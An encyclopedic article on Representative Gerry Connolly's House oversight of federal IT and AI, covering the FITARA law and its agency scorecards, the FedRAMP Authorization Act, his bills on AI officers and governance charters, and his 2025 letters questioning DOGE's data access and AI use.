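# Gerry Connolly and House oversight of federal IT and AI

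## Connolly's committee posts, the FITARA law and its scorecard

Gerald "Gerry" Connolly (1950–2025) was a Democratic politician who represented Virginia's 11th congressional district, in the suburbs of Washington, from January 2009 until his death on 21 May 2025. Before entering the House, he chaired the board that runs Fairfax County. In Congress he specialised in how federal agencies buy and run their computer systems. He co-wrote the main law on the subject, the Federal Information Technology Acquisition Reform Act of 2014 (FITARA), and spent about ten years pressing agencies to follow it, chiefly by helping to give them public letter grades. His bills and letters on agencies' use of artificial intelligence came later, while he held the same committee seats.

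### Chair and ranking member

Those seats were on the House Oversight Committee, whose full name has changed between Congresses. It is the House's chief investigative panel, according to the Office of Congressman John Mica's *Oversight and Government Reform*, and it oversees every federal department, agency and programme.

The House majority party supplies the chair of each committee and subcommittee, and the senior member from the other party is the ranking member. A chair schedules hearings, sets their subjects and picks most of the witnesses. The chair of a full committee can usually issue subpoenas too, because committees tend to delegate that power. A ranking member can question witnesses, invite a few chosen by the minority, write to agencies and move to issue a subpoena. The majority can vote that motion down, and an agency that ignores a ranking member's letter faces no legal penalty.

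Connolly spent more years as a ranking member than as a chair. By February 2013 he was ranking member of the Subcommittee on Government Operations, according to the House Oversight Committee's *Subcommittee on Government Operations*. The membership list in the committee's *House Report 113-303* (2013) shows that Elijah Cummings of Maryland was the top Democrat on the full committee, though some accounts give Connolly that post in those years. After Democrats won the House in 2018, Connolly chaired Government Operations from 2019 until January 2023.

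In December 2022 Connolly ran for the senior Democratic post on the full committee and lost to Jamie Raskin of Maryland by 133 votes to 75, according to Axios' *Raskin elected top Democrat on House Oversight Committee* (2022). Republicans, who had just won the House, split the Government Operations subcommittee in two. Connolly became ranking member of the half that dealt with technology, the Subcommittee on Cybersecurity, Information Technology, and Government Innovation, under the Republican chair Nancy Mace of South Carolina, as Nextgov's *House Oversight Subcommittee Ranking Members, Assignments Announced* (2023) reported. He won the full committee's ranking post for the Congress that began in January 2025 and took leave from the post on 28 April, less than a month before he died.

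### The law

In 2015 the federal government was spending about $80 billion a year on IT, 80 per cent of it on outdated systems, according to Will Hurd, a Texas Republican who presided at the hearing published as the House Oversight Committee's *The Federal Information Technology Reform Act's (FITARA) Role in Reducing IT Acquisition* (2015). Connolly thought the problem was that nobody was in charge. He told a hearing covered by FedScoop that the 24 largest agencies had some 250 people with the title of chief information officer (CIO), which no private corporation of any size would tolerate. None of them, he argued, had enough authority to manage an agency's IT spending. He later said that an official's position in the organisation mattered, because colleagues thank one who works "in the bowels of the basement" for the advice and carry on as before, but listen to one who sees the boss every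 day.

Connolly wrote the bill with Darrell Issa, the California Republican who then chaired the full committee. The House passed it, as H.R. 1232, by voice vote on 25 February 2014. Congress then included a version in the annual defence authorisation act, which became law on 19 December 2014. The House bill would have left each agency with a single CIO, but the final law did not go that far. Connolly said in 2022 that its drafters wanted to respect the culture of agencies with several missions, so they aimed for a CIO who was first among equals and reported to the agency head.

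FITARA applies to the 24 agencies under the Chief Financial Officers Act of 1990, though only in part to the Department of Defense. Its central provisions govern IT spending. Each agency's CIO takes part in planning and budgeting and must approve the agency's IT budget request. Agencies other than Defense also need the CIO's review and approval before they sign an IT contract or ask to shift IT funds to another purpose. The agency's CIO must also approve the appointment of any CIO in its bureaus.

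Other provisions produce information that outsiders can check. CIOs rate each major investment by risk, and the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that sets management policy, posts the ratings on a public website called the IT Dashboard. An investment that stays at high risk for four consecutive quarters triggers a review of the causes. Agencies examine their whole IT portfolio every year for waste and duplication, and OMB reports the savings to Congress. Agencies must also plan to close surplus data centres. CIOs must certify that projects use incremental development, which means delivering working software in small instalments instead of all at once after several years.

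The government knew little about its own equipment, including how many data centres it had. Connolly told the 2015 hearing that officials had started with a list of 1,600 and aimed to halve it, but then found 6,100 more and kept finding others. He put the total at roughly 8,700 by the time of the hearing.

### How the committee graded agencies

The Clinger-Cohen Act of 1996 had also tried to reform federal IT management. Connolly thought it fell short because Congress did not monitor how agencies carried it out. The scorecard was meant to fix this for FITARA. Two Oversight subcommittees issued the first one on 4 November 2015, and new editions followed roughly twice a year.

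Committee staff chose the categories and scoring methods. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, then collected the data and did the scoring, as the House Oversight Committee's *COR Biannual Scorecard* (2022) explains. The first edition had four categories, all from FITARA: incremental development, risk ratings, savings from portfolio reviews, and data centres. Later editions added software licences, funds for replacing old systems, cybersecurity, the move to new telecommunications contracts, and whether the CIO reported to the agency's head or deputy. Most of the data were already public. In *Biannual Scorecards Have Evolved and Served as Effective Oversight Tools*, GAO's director for IT, Harris (2022), traced five of the eight categories then in use to the IT Dashboard. The rest came from organisation charts, a telecommunications tracker and agencies' written answers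 to the subcommittee.

In July 2022, the scorecard graded two categories, risk ratings and portfolio savings, on a fixed curve: the top eight agencies got an A, the next six a B, the next six a C, the next three a D, and the last one an F. The CIO's place in the hierarchy added a plus or a minus, and a minus also lowered the overall grade by a full letter. By September 2024, the committee's Democrats and GAO had replaced the curve with percentages. The Department of Labor's figures in MeriTalk's *Scorecard 18* (2024) are an example.

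| Category | What GAO measured | Labor's result | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incremental development | Software projects that affirm using it | 18 of 18 (100%) | A |
| Investment evaluation | Major investments the CIO evaluated in the current or previous fiscal year | 17 of 17 (100%) | A |
| Cloud computing | Procurement requirements met | 50% | F |
| Modernisation fund | Type of fund, and who controls it | 100% | A |
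| Cybersecurity | Average of the inspector general's assessment (85.7%) and a federal progress score (95.9%) | 90.775% | A |
| Telecommunications | Services moved off the expiring contracts | 100% | A |

The six results average 90.129 per cent, which matches the overall figure in the file and is an A. Labor narrowly got the top grade despite failing on cloud purchasing. Two years earlier, the old method had produced nearly the opposite effect. In July 2022 Labor had five As and a D in cybersecurity, but its CIO did not report to the secretary or the deputy, and the department finished with a B-minus.

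### Grades and savings

The grades rose a great deal, but unevenly. On the first scorecard, no agency got an A and 17 of the 24 got a D or an F. The number at C or above fell from 19 to 15 between November 2017 and May 2018, but in mid-2020 every agency passed for the first time. The table shows the grades beside the savings that agencies had reported by each date. The last savings figure is the sum of the 24 agencies' entries on the September 2024 scorecard.

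| Scorecard | Agencies with an A | Agencies at C or above | Reported savings |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2015 | 0 | 7 | $3.4 billion |
| December 2021 | 2 | 24 | $23.5 billion |
| July 2022 | 1 | 22 | $24.8 billion |
| September 2023 | 3 | 24 | $25.5 billion |
| September 2024 | 13 | 24 | $31.4 billion |

The jump to 13 As may partly reflect how the grades were calculated. The curve had limited two categories to eight As each, and by 2024 neither category counted towards the grade. In the investment evaluation category, which measured only whether the CIO had recently reviewed each major investment, 23 of 24 agencies got an A. The Pentagon rose from a D-plus in July 2022 to an A in September 2024, but it had no cybersecurity score on the later card, so its average was based on five categories instead of six.

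The savings total is also less certain than it looks. Carol Harris of GAO told Connolly's subcommittee in July 2022 that the portfolio reviews behind the savings were an OMB initiative, but that they would not have succeeded without FITARA and the scorecard (House Oversight Committee, *FITARA 14.0*, 2022). That seems a fair claim about influence, but it doesn't mean the law produced the whole sum. The count starts in 2012, two years before FITARA, and had reached about $3.4 billion when the first scorecard came out. Agencies report the figures themselves, and they include "avoidances", money an agency says it would otherwise have spent. GAO also varied in what it said the total covered. In January 2022 Harris included about $7 billion from data centres, but in July she said the total left data centres out.

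The change in CIOs' standing is easier to verify, but smaller than Connolly suggested. He told the July 2022 hearing that the share reporting to the agency head had risen from 50 per cent to more than 90. By then, 16 CIOs reported fully to the head, up from 12. His figure also included six who reported to the head only on some decisions.

### Criticisms and Connolly's replies

Members of both parties knew from the start that the grades rested on agencies' own reports. Hurd said so when he released the first scorecard. Mark Meadows, the North Carolina Republican who chaired the Government Operations subcommittee, added that some agencies had received the benefit of the doubt. Connolly called the reporting a kind of self-certification and asked agencies to treat the result as a snapshot rather than a "scarlet letter".

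In July 2022, the committee stopped inferring incremental development from projects' start and finish dates and went back to using agencies' own certifications. NASA's score rose from 16 per cent to 100 in about seven months, and the Social Security Administration's from 0 to 100, while Treasury's fell from 75 to 0. Agencies could not have changed their software practices that quickly, so the swings reflected the change in method. The risk category rewarded agencies for admitting risk, on the theory that most of them hid it, and NASA got an F because it reported no major investment in trouble.

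Republicans pressed hardest on cybersecurity. OMB had stopped publishing one of the two sets of data behind that grade, which left only the inspectors general's assessments, and ten agencies failed. Jody Hice of Georgia, the subcommittee's ranking Republican, asked Harris whether the cyber grade was "relatively worthless". She would not go that far, but she agreed that it did not reflect agencies' real position. The Environmental Protection Agency received a D, the best grade it could get, because its inspector general assessed only up to level 3 on a five-level scale. Connolly blamed OMB for withholding the data and compared it to a student who fails for not handing in a term paper. He was right about the cause, but that did little to justify publishing the grade.

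At the same hearing Jake LaTurner, a Kansas Republican, complained of "box-checking" hearings twice a year. Connolly responded by citing the $24.8 billion and the CIOs' new access to their bosses. David Shive, the CIO of the General Services Administration (GSA), gave better evidence when he testified that decision-makers in his agency asked him why his scores moved and what resources he needed to keep doing well. The scorecard was supposed to work this way, though Shive had reasons to be polite to the people who graded him. When Andrew Clyde of Georgia objected that some categories had no basis in FITARA, Harris replied that they came from other laws and used data that agencies already produced.

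Harris also criticised grading on a curve, which she said had helped agencies in the early years but now discouraged them. Connolly was sceptical, because 15 grades had not changed and he suspected that agencies had eased off. GAO also wanted the committee to measure the replacement of obsolete systems, which Harris and Franks (2022), in *Evolving the Scorecard Remains Important for Monitoring Agencies' Progress*, listed among several possible additions. Its absence was a large gap in a scorecard about IT spending, because so much of the money went on maintaining old systems.

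The subcommittee also retired scorecard categories once every agency had done well in them. It dropped software licences after the number of agencies with proper inventories rose from three to all 24, and dropped the original data-centre measure after all 24 got As. GAO treated the removals as a sign of success, but they also affected overall grades. Eight agencies' grades fell in July 2022, and none would have fallen under the previous method. Connolly, who had chaired the subcommittee when it retired both categories, said in a September 2024 interview for FedScoop's *FITARA scorecard sees sweeping improvements, as agencies look ahead to FedRAMP* that lawmakers had retired categories for good performance "only to see regression".

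### Scorecards without hearings

Until the end of 2022 the scorecard had bipartisan support and came with a formal hearing. That stopped when Republicans took over the House. Mace had pledged to continue the hearings, but by September 2023 the year's first scorecard was later than any before it. Connolly issued it himself at a roundtable with GAO and officials from five agencies, and no Republicans took part. "We could not allow a lapse in the scorecard," he said, according to Washington Technology's *Connolly releases new FITARA scores without usual committee hearing* (2023). He issued scorecards himself again in early 2024, when he complained that the majority had "turned its back" on the project (MeriTalk), and that September (Government Executive, 2024).

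Connolly could evidently keep the grades going as ranking member. GAO still did the scoring, and CIOs still attended, though they didn't have to. But he could not hold a formal hearing. In 2022, witnesses had testified under oath, and the sharpest questions about data quality had come from the Republicans, who were now absent.

### The FedRAMP Authorization Act

Connolly's other IT law put FedRAMP, the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program, into statute. The program has checked the security of commercial cloud services for the government since 2011, but for its first decade it was based only on executive policy. The House passed one version of his bill in January 2021. Congress enacted the measure in December 2022, during Connolly's last weeks as a subcommittee chair, as part of that year's defence authorisation act.

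FedRAMP is meant to let many agencies reuse a single security assessment of a cloud service. An independent assessor tests the provider's security controls, and the results go into a shared repository. Before an agency starts to authorise a cloud service, it must check the repository for an existing FedRAMP authorisation. If it finds one, it must use the existing assessment as far as practicable, and the law presumes that assessment to be adequate. This saves the agency most of the testing, but it must still decide whether to let the service run on its data, and it remains responsible for the risk. If it approves the service, it issues an authorisation to operate and sends GSA a copy. The same rules apply to most commercial AI models because agencies reach them through cloud services.

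The Act also created a broader board to replace the panel of three agencies' CIOs that had approved many services. Connolly was still uneasy about the change in September 2024. He told FedScoop that companies needed a level playing field and a process predictable enough to budget for, which FedRAMP had originally promised. As passed, the Act expires in December 2027.

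## Bills and hearings on AI in federal agencies, 2022–2024

One of the first AI measures Connolly worked on was the AI Training Act (H.R. 7683), which he helped get through the Oversight Committee in 2022, while he still chaired a subcommittee. Congress enacted a Senate version that October. The law requires OMB and GSA to teach the officials who buy technology and manage federal programmes about AI's capabilities and risks. In 2023, he and Nancy Mace got the AI Training Expansion Act (H.R. 4503) through the committee. It would have extended the training to more of the executive branch, but it never became law.

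### Connolly's statements at the hearings

The IT subcommittee devoted its first hearing under Mace, on 8 March 2023, to AI. Connolly's *Opening Statement* (2023) covered research funding, competition with China, deepfakes and unemployment, but its main request was for a framework for the government's own use of AI. His most concrete point concerned data, where he said "equity is accuracy": if a model learns to recognise lung disease from scans of one part of the population, doctors may apply it wrongly to everyone else.

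By September 2023, Connolly was concentrating on how agencies were using AI. In his statement for the *Hearing on "How are Federal Agencies Harnessing Artificial Intelligence?"* (2023), he cited uses he approved of, including chatbots at the housing department and the immigration service, and software that defended government networks. He also warned about faulty facial recognition and opaque sentencing algorithms. He applied the argument behind the FITARA scorecard to AI, saying that "rules are only as successful as the oversight efforts that enforce them." He wanted the committee to check how agencies defined AI, how they evaluated systems before buying them, and what rules they set for their use, though he did not propose grading agencies on these points.

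The third hearing, on 21 March 2024, was more partisan. Mace's majority titled it "White House Overreach on AI" and aimed it at the executive order President Biden had signed in October 2023. The order gave agencies a long list of tasks. It also used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law, to make developers of the most powerful models report their safety tests to the government. Republican critics thought this stretched a law meant for national emergencies, and that rules for private developers should come from Congress. They also feared that regulation would slow innovation. The witnesses included analysts from the Cato Institute, the R Street Institute and the Abundance Institute, all of which favour light regulation.

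In *Ranking Member Connolly's Opening Statement at Subcommittee Hearing* (2024), Connolly replied by reading three passages from witnesses whom the Republican majority had invited to an earlier hearing on the order. Two called the order an important or big first step, and the third praised its use of a risk framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology. He also quoted Rumman Chowdhury, an AI researcher at Harvard, who said that "brakes help you drive faster."

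It was a good debating move, but it answered only part of the objection. The passages showed that some of the majority's witnesses liked the order's direction, not that Biden had the legal authority for all of it. Two of the three also said that Congress now had to act, and Connolly agreed. He said he would introduce a bill to responsibly speed up civil servants' use of AI, probably the AI LEAD Act, which he introduced in June.

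He also told the hearing that AI "must empower workers, not replace them", and that this would take investment in education. He did not explain how an agency should tell whether AI was empowering workers or replacing them. His bill would have left part of that question to GAO, which would have assessed the federal and private jobs that AI might displace.

### Counting the government's uses of AI

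In the same statement, Connolly said 24 agencies had already implemented over 700 uses of AI, but three months earlier GAO had counted about 200 current uses and about 1,000 planned ones.

In December 2020, President Trump's Executive Order 13960 required agencies to list their current and planned uses of AI and, in most cases, to publish the list. Congress put the requirement into law with the Advancing American AI Act, part of the December 2022 defence act that also included Connolly's FedRAMP measure. Each entry in these AI use case inventories describes a purpose, such as sorting benefit claims, so one model can appear in several entries.

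GAO's figures of 200 and 1,000 came from its survey of 23 large civilian agencies, 20 of which reported using AI. The figure of 700 matches the government's combined public list for 2023. Agencies can leave sensitive uses and much research off their public lists, which probably explains why GAO's total was higher. But the lists include unfinished projects, so Connolly was wrong to describe all 700 as implemented.

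The inventory entries were poor. In the December 2023 report, GAO told 15 agencies to add missing information to their inventories and bring the data into line with the guidance. The Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, called the information "inconsistent and unclear" that year. The House Committee on Oversight and Accountability quoted that description in *Federal A.I. Governance and Transparency Act of 2024* (2024), its report on the second of the two bills described below.

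OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) required agencies to send their latest AI inventories to OMB by 22 December 2025 and publish them by 28 January 2026. The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies are exempt, and other agencies leave out national security systems and most basic and applied research. They can report 20 common office uses, such as drafting documents or transcribing meetings, collectively. An agency may withhold an entry where the law protects the information, but not to avoid embarrassment or to hide inefficiency.

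| Reporting year | Uses | Notes |
|---|---|---|
| 2023, GAO's survey | About 1,200 | About 1,000 of them only planned |
| 2023, public list | Over 700 | The figure Connolly cited |
| 2024, first version | 1,757 | Several agencies missed the deadline |
| 2024, updated version | 2,133 | |
| 2025 | 3,611 | NASA's research uses included |

The press reported different growth rates because there were two versions of the 2024 list. GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) compared the new total with the first version and found a rise of 105 per cent. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* used the updated version, which is the better comparison, and found a rise of 70 per cent. Even 70 per cent overstates the growth in actual use. NASA, which accounted for more than a quarter of the government's whole increase, went from 18 entries to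 425 and told FedScoop that the main reason was a change in reporting.

The 2025 list marks 445 uses as "high-impact", which means they must meet minimum safeguards. For those already in operation, agencies must state whether they tested the system beforehand and assessed its effects, and whether they monitor it and offer an appeal. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) found that more than 85 per cent of these deployed uses lacked some of the required information. This is a much more serious problem than the disputes over totals, because a person harmed by a system would need the missing information.

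Agencies also have a lot of room to avoid the high-impact label. Under Biden, the stricter rules covered AI that controlled or "significantly influenced" an outcome. The Trump administration narrowed this to AI that serves as the "principal basis" for one. Of the uses flagged under Biden's rules that Brookings could match between years, 175 kept a high-impact label and 32 lost it. Nine of the 32 were law enforcement uses at the Justice Department, some of which help sort threats reported to FBI field offices. Agencies justified more than half of the downgrades by saying that AI was not the principal basis for the decision.

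Much of the remaining inventory information lacks detail. *AI Use by the US Government Is Ballooning*, an essay on Schneier on Security, complains that a typical description is one sentence long. Still, the inventory law gave Connolly a specific legal requirement to cite in 2025, when he accused DOGE of using AI that agencies had not disclosed.

### The AI LEAD Act

Connolly introduced the AI Leadership to Enable Accountable Deployment Act (H.R. 8756) on 14 June 2024 with Andrew Garbarino, a New York Republican. Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, and John Cornyn, a Texas Republican, had already introduced a Senate version. A Connolly aide told FedScoop (*Bipartisan bill requiring agency CAIOs gets House companion*, 2024) that the bill was meant to put into law the chief AI officer position that Biden's order and an OMB memo had created. A later president could revoke either document without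 Congress.

The text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI LEAD Act* (2024) sets a series of deadlines, counted from the day the bill became law:

- Within 45 days, the head of every agency names a chief AI officer (CAIO). At the 24 largest agencies, this must be an executive ranked above the top grade of the ordinary civil service pay scale.
- Within 90 days, OMB sets up a council of CAIOs, with its own director in the chair.
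- Within 120 days, OMB tells the 24 largest agencies to create AI coordination boards, which their CAIOs chair.
- Within two years, GAO reports on how well the officers and boards are working, and separately on the effect of biased data.

Every agency would also write an AI strategy, with no deadline. Within five years, OMB would issue new instructions on who should lead on AI. The Act would expire 90 days after that, which suggests that Connolly and his colleagues did not expect the arrangement to suit the technology for long.

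MeriTalk pointed out that the bill covered every agency, whereas Biden's OMB had told the 24 largest to appoint CAIOs. The bill's changes to the boards were arguably a step backwards. OMB had made each agency's deputy secretary the chair and the CAIO the vice-chair. The bill made the CAIO the chair and the deputy secretary only a possible member, which might have given the boards more expertise but less power to settle disputes.

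The CAIO would also have had less power than CIOs, who gained the right to approve budgets and contracts under FITARA. The CAIO would have had a "significant role" in budget decisions and taken part in reviews of AI purchases, but without a veto over either. The bill left OMB to decide whom the CAIO should report to. These limits are surprising because Connolly had argued for a decade that technology officials need formal authority and access to the head of their agency. He may have accepted them because the House bill was identical to the Senate's, and strengthening it would have created two versions.

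### AI governance charters

The Federal AI Governance and Transparency Act (H.R. 7532) was broader, and Connolly had a smaller role in it. James Comer, the Kentucky Republican who chaired the full committee, introduced it on 5 March 2024. Connolly was one of seven cosponsors, who ranged from Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez on the left to Clay Higgins on the right.

The bill would require much more detail than the inventories do. An agency would have to publish an AI governance charter before using any system that met OMB's definition of high risk or that trained on, used or produced records about individuals. GSA would collect the charters on one public website. Research projects would be exempt. For national security systems, an agency would keep a charter but not publish it. In other cases, an agency head could waive publication only with OMB's approval and after telling Congress and the agency's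 inspector general.

Agencies would also set up a way to notify people when AI had decided their case alone or had "substantively and meaningfully" informed the decision. They would adjust their appeals processes, "as necessary and appropriate", so that those people could get a review independent of the AI. Every two years, each inspector general would check whether the agency's charters were complete and its policies sound.

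The Small Business Administration's inspector general conducted a similar review in 2026 without the bill. The review found that the agency needed an AI governance board, a generative AI strategy and better classification of high-impact uses, according to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026). The bill would have made such reviews routine at every agency with an inspector general.

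The two bills made different officials responsible for AI at each agency. H.R. 7532 gave the agency's CIO "primary authority and accountability" for compliance, as FITARA had done for IT in general. The committee reasoned that AI runs on ordinary federal systems and data, so a separate regime would produce overlapping and competing rules. The AI LEAD Act instead created a new officer, whose duties included a risk plan for the agency's uses of AI.

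Connolly supported both. They could have worked together, because the AI LEAD Act let a CAIO hold another job if the agency described the other duties to Congress. The Department of Homeland Security already combined the posts. Eric Hysen, who testified at the September 2023 hearing, was its CIO and became its first CAIO. But at an agency where different people held the posts, both could have claimed the authority to decide whether a risky system could go ahead. Connolly had wanted FITARA to solve a larger version of this problem.

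### An example: a model that looks for benefits fraud

Suppose an agency that pays disability benefits buys a model to detect fraud. The model scores each claim using the claimant's earnings and medical records. Staff suspend payment on high-scoring claims, and an investigator then decides whether to end the benefit.

H.R. 7532 would require a charter for the model because it reads records about individuals, even if the agency argued that the investigator makes the final decision. Under the 2025 inventory rules, that argument might well keep the model out of the high-impact category, and the agency could then skip the questions on testing and appeals. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on AI policy in Biden's White House, told FedScoop that it can be very hard to tell whether AI is the principal basis for a decision. It is much easier to establish whether AI is part of the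 process, and the bill's wording is closer to that test.

The table compares what the public would learn from the charter with what the 2025 inventory asks for.

| Subject | Charter under H.R. 7532 | 2025 inventory |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible officials | Names and direct contact details of those responsible for the scores and for maintenance | An email address |
| Supplier | The developer and details of the contract | The vendor's name |
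| Training data | The types of data behind training and testing, or why the agency cannot say | A description of the data |
| Testing | A list of audits, tests and risk assessments, with who did them, plus the plan for further checks | Whether testing and monitoring take place, if the use is deployed and high-impact |
| Effect on decisions | How scores inform decisions, and which other agencies rely on those decisions | The model's purpose and outputs |
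| Personal records | The record systems involved, with their Privacy Act notices | Whether the use involves personal information, with a link to any public privacy assessment |
| Appeals | How claimants receive notice and can appeal | Whether an appeal process exists, if the use is deployed and high-impact |

The last row matters most for a claimant whose payments have stopped. The agency would have to tell her in plain language that it had used a model in its decision, and she could ask for a review that did not depend on the model's score. The row on personal records covers a separate risk that exists even if the scores are accurate. Experts GAO consulted for *OMB Action Needed to Address Privacy-Related Gaps in Federal Guidance* (2026) warned that AI may reveal sensitive information from the raw data it uses.

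The charter would list the audits but need not give their results, so the claimant could still learn that somebody had tested the model without learning how often it flagged honest people. The inventory is better on one point, because it includes a question about which demographic variables a model uses and the bill had no equivalent. The bill also did not compel agencies to release information that they could withhold under the Freedom of Information Act, which protects some law enforcement techniques and trade secrets. An agency using a vendor's software to detect fraud would probably invoke both protections.

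### What happened to the bills

The committee approved H.R. 7532 on 7 March 2024, two days after Comer introduced it. The vote was 36 to 3, with Connolly in favour, according to the House Committee on Oversight and Accountability's *Roll Call* (2024). The Congressional Budget Office estimated that the charters and reports would cost only $6 million through 2029, because it expected existing executive policies to satisfy most of the requirements. The committee did not file its report until 18 December, when the bill went onto the House calendar. The bill died when the Congress ended about two weeks later without a vote by the full House.

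The House sent the AI LEAD Act to the Oversight and Science committees on the day Connolly introduced it, but neither acted on it (GovInfo, 2024). Zachary Nunn, an Iowa Republican, became its second cosponsor in December. The Senate version cleared its committee in July 2023 and reached the Senate calendar in September 2024, but went no further.

Most of what the AI LEAD Act would have protected survived without it. Trump revoked Biden's AI order in January 2025, but OMB kept the chief AI officers and the inventories. The bill would not have stopped OMB from narrowing the high-impact category, because it set no government-wide definition of risk. The failure of H.R. 7532 probably mattered more. That bill also left the definition of high risk to OMB, but it would have put its second trigger, the use of personal records, in the statute, where OMB could not remove it by memo.

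The AI LEAD Act has since returned as part of the American Leadership in AI Act (H.R. 8516), which Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced on 27 April 2026. Nextgov's *Lieu and Obernolte introduce consolidated AI bill package* (2026) traced the package to earlier bills and a 2024 House task force. One subtitle has the AI LEAD Act's full name, and in the text from the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) its sections follow the same order: a CAIO council, agency AI officers, coordination, GAO reports and later guidance. It also keeps the deadlines of 45, 90 and 120 days, according to a summary by PolicyRisk. The package went to seven House committees, and LegiScan's *American Leadership in AI Act* (2026) still listed it as pending in September 2026. A Senate bill from September 2025 is also called the AI LEAD Act, but it concerns legal standards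 for AI products and is unrelated to Connolly's bill.

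## Letters on DOGE's access to data and use of AI, January to May 2025

Connolly planned to use his position as the full committee's ranking member to continue his earlier work. In January 2025 he told FedScoop that he wanted the full committee to hold FITARA hearings, and that he wanted the government to replace old systems and have an "AI-savvy" workforce. He also said that revoking Biden's AI order would be a mistake.

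Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on 20 January 2025 and created DOGE the same day. The order creating DOGE told agency heads to give it full and prompt access to their unclassified records and IT systems, as far as the law allowed. Connolly spent most of the four months before his death in May asking what DOGE was doing with that access. That spring, House Oversight Democrats counted more than 150 investigations and letters of inquiry about the administration. The table lists the main ones on data and AI.

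| Date (2025) | Recipient | Laws cited | Main request | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 February | Office of Personnel Management (OPM) | E-Government Act | Details of new equipment, who installed it and its security approval | 14 February for records, 18 February for answers |
| 25 February | President Trump | None by name | Machines DOGE had introduced, people with administrator access, security incidents | 11 March |
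| 6 March | The 24 largest agencies | None as violated | All records on DOGE, its staff's access and any breaches | 14 March |
| 12 March | The same 24 agencies | Privacy Act, FISMA, E-Government Act, Advancing American AI Act | AI software in use, the data put into it and the people responsible | 26 March |
| Mid-April | Inspectors general for the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB) and the Labor Department | Privacy Act and FISMA, in a follow-up to the NLRB | An investigation of alleged data removal | Immediate |
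| 17 April | Social Security's inspector general | Privacy Act | An investigation of a cross-agency database | Immediate |
| 15 May | The tax system's acting inspector general | None as violated | An investigation of IRS systems and data sharing | 29 May |

### From OPM's server to all 24 agencies

In late January, OPM, which manages the federal workforce, began sending test emails to millions of employees from a new address. It then emailed them an offer to resign, headed "Fork in the Road". Connolly and Shontel Brown of Ohio, the IT subcommittee's new ranking member, wrote to OPM about reports that someone had connected a server of unknown origin to its network to send the emails.

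Connolly and Brown (2025) inferred from press coverage that OPM had been unable to email so many people a few days earlier and probably could not have lawfully acquired the means to do so since. According to The Hill, their question about who had installed the server alluded to a Reddit post. Their other complaint was better sourced. Reuters had reported that Musk's aides had locked senior career staff out of systems holding workers' Social Security numbers, home addresses and appraisals.

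OPM missed both deadlines. In the letter to Trump, which Melanie Stansbury of New Mexico also signed, House Oversight Democrats made the same charge about other agencies. They relied partly on Shodan, a search engine for devices reachable from the internet. They concluded from its results that outsiders could reach the Treasury's Secure Payment System, which distributes more than $5 trillion a year, and that four national laboratories had exposed entry points to their computers.

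The Shodan evidence was the weakest in any of the letters. A Shodan result can show that a login page can be reached from the public internet, but not that DOGE put it there or that a stranger could get past it. Organisations expose some login pages on purpose so that people can sign in remotely. The three Democrats cited no evidence that DOGE staff had been at the laboratories' servers. Two days later, Connolly joined Senator Elizabeth Warren of Massachusetts in a letter about DOGE's website, which they said failed to protect sensitive national security information, according to the Office of Sen. Elizabeth Warren's *Warren, Connolly, Stansbury, House Oversight Members Open Investigation Into DOGE.gov* (2025).

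On 6 March, Connolly asked each of the 24 largest agencies for the names, positions, clearances and system permissions of everyone working for DOGE there, and for the safeguards that applied to them. This request was reasonable, and an agency with good records could have met it quickly. But he also gave the agencies eight days to produce every document and communication that mentioned Musk or DOGE. No large department could have searched all its records in that time, even if it had wanted to help.

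### The AI letters of 12 March

Six days later Connolly wrote to the same agencies about AI. His main example was the Department of Education. The Washington Post had reported on 6 February that DOGE staff were putting the department's data into AI software through a private cloud service. The data included internal financial records and personal details of people who managed grants. In one incident, staff allegedly uploaded staffing and spending reports and asked the software to find "inefficiencies" and ways to cut the budget by more than half, according to the press release reproduced in Blue Virginia's *Ranking House Oversight Committee Member Gerry Connolly (D-VA11) Demands Answers After Reports* (2025).

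Connolly then named Inventry.ai, a supply chain management product, as one that DOGE might have used. FedScoop's *Top Oversight Democrat warns of DOGE AI use in federal agencies* traced the claim to an analysis by the Cyber-Intelligence Brief, which had found government internet addresses linked to the product. The analysis described signs of a "massive firehose of data" going to the company, and Connolly thought the data was probably the Education Department's.

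That conclusion took several steps. The analysts had evidence of connections between government addresses and the company, and they inferred the volume of data from network traffic. Connolly then linked that data to the Post's story, which was about DOGE staff at one department. Traffic records alone would not normally show which files had moved or who had sent them. His statement that Inventry.ai had no FedRAMP approval was better supported, and anyone could check it against a public list.

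His third concern was Grok, the AI model developed by Musk's company xAI. Connolly wrote that Musk might be using government data to "supercharge" Grok for commercial advantage and private enrichment, but he offered no evidence that this had happened. Musk did have a conflict of interest, because his staff had access to data that would be valuable to any AI developer and that xAI's competitors could not get.

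Connolly cited several laws, which covered different parts of the problem:

- The Privacy Act of 1974 limits when an agency may disclose records about a person without that person's consent.
- FISMA, the federal information security law, requires agencies to protect their data and systems.
- The E-Government Act of 2002 requires privacy assessments for many systems that hold personal information.
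- The Advancing American AI Act requires the inventories of AI uses.

The press release linked these laws too loosely when it warned that DOGE risked violating the first three if its vendors lacked FedRAMP approval. Missing approval is a serious warning sign, but it does not by itself prove a breach of the Privacy Act, which depends on what records the agency disclosed and to whom. The inventory law was also poorly suited to finding out what DOGE was doing that month, because agencies update their lists only about once a year.

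According to MeriTalk, Connolly requested documents identifying every AI product in use since 20 January, the data sources involved, the legal authority for using them and the privacy protections in place. He also asked for the names of the people who had put sensitive data into AI tools. According to an extract from WIRED in The Jackpot's *Democrats Demand Answers on DOGE's Use of AI*, the requests were also meant to establish whether Musk would benefit financially.

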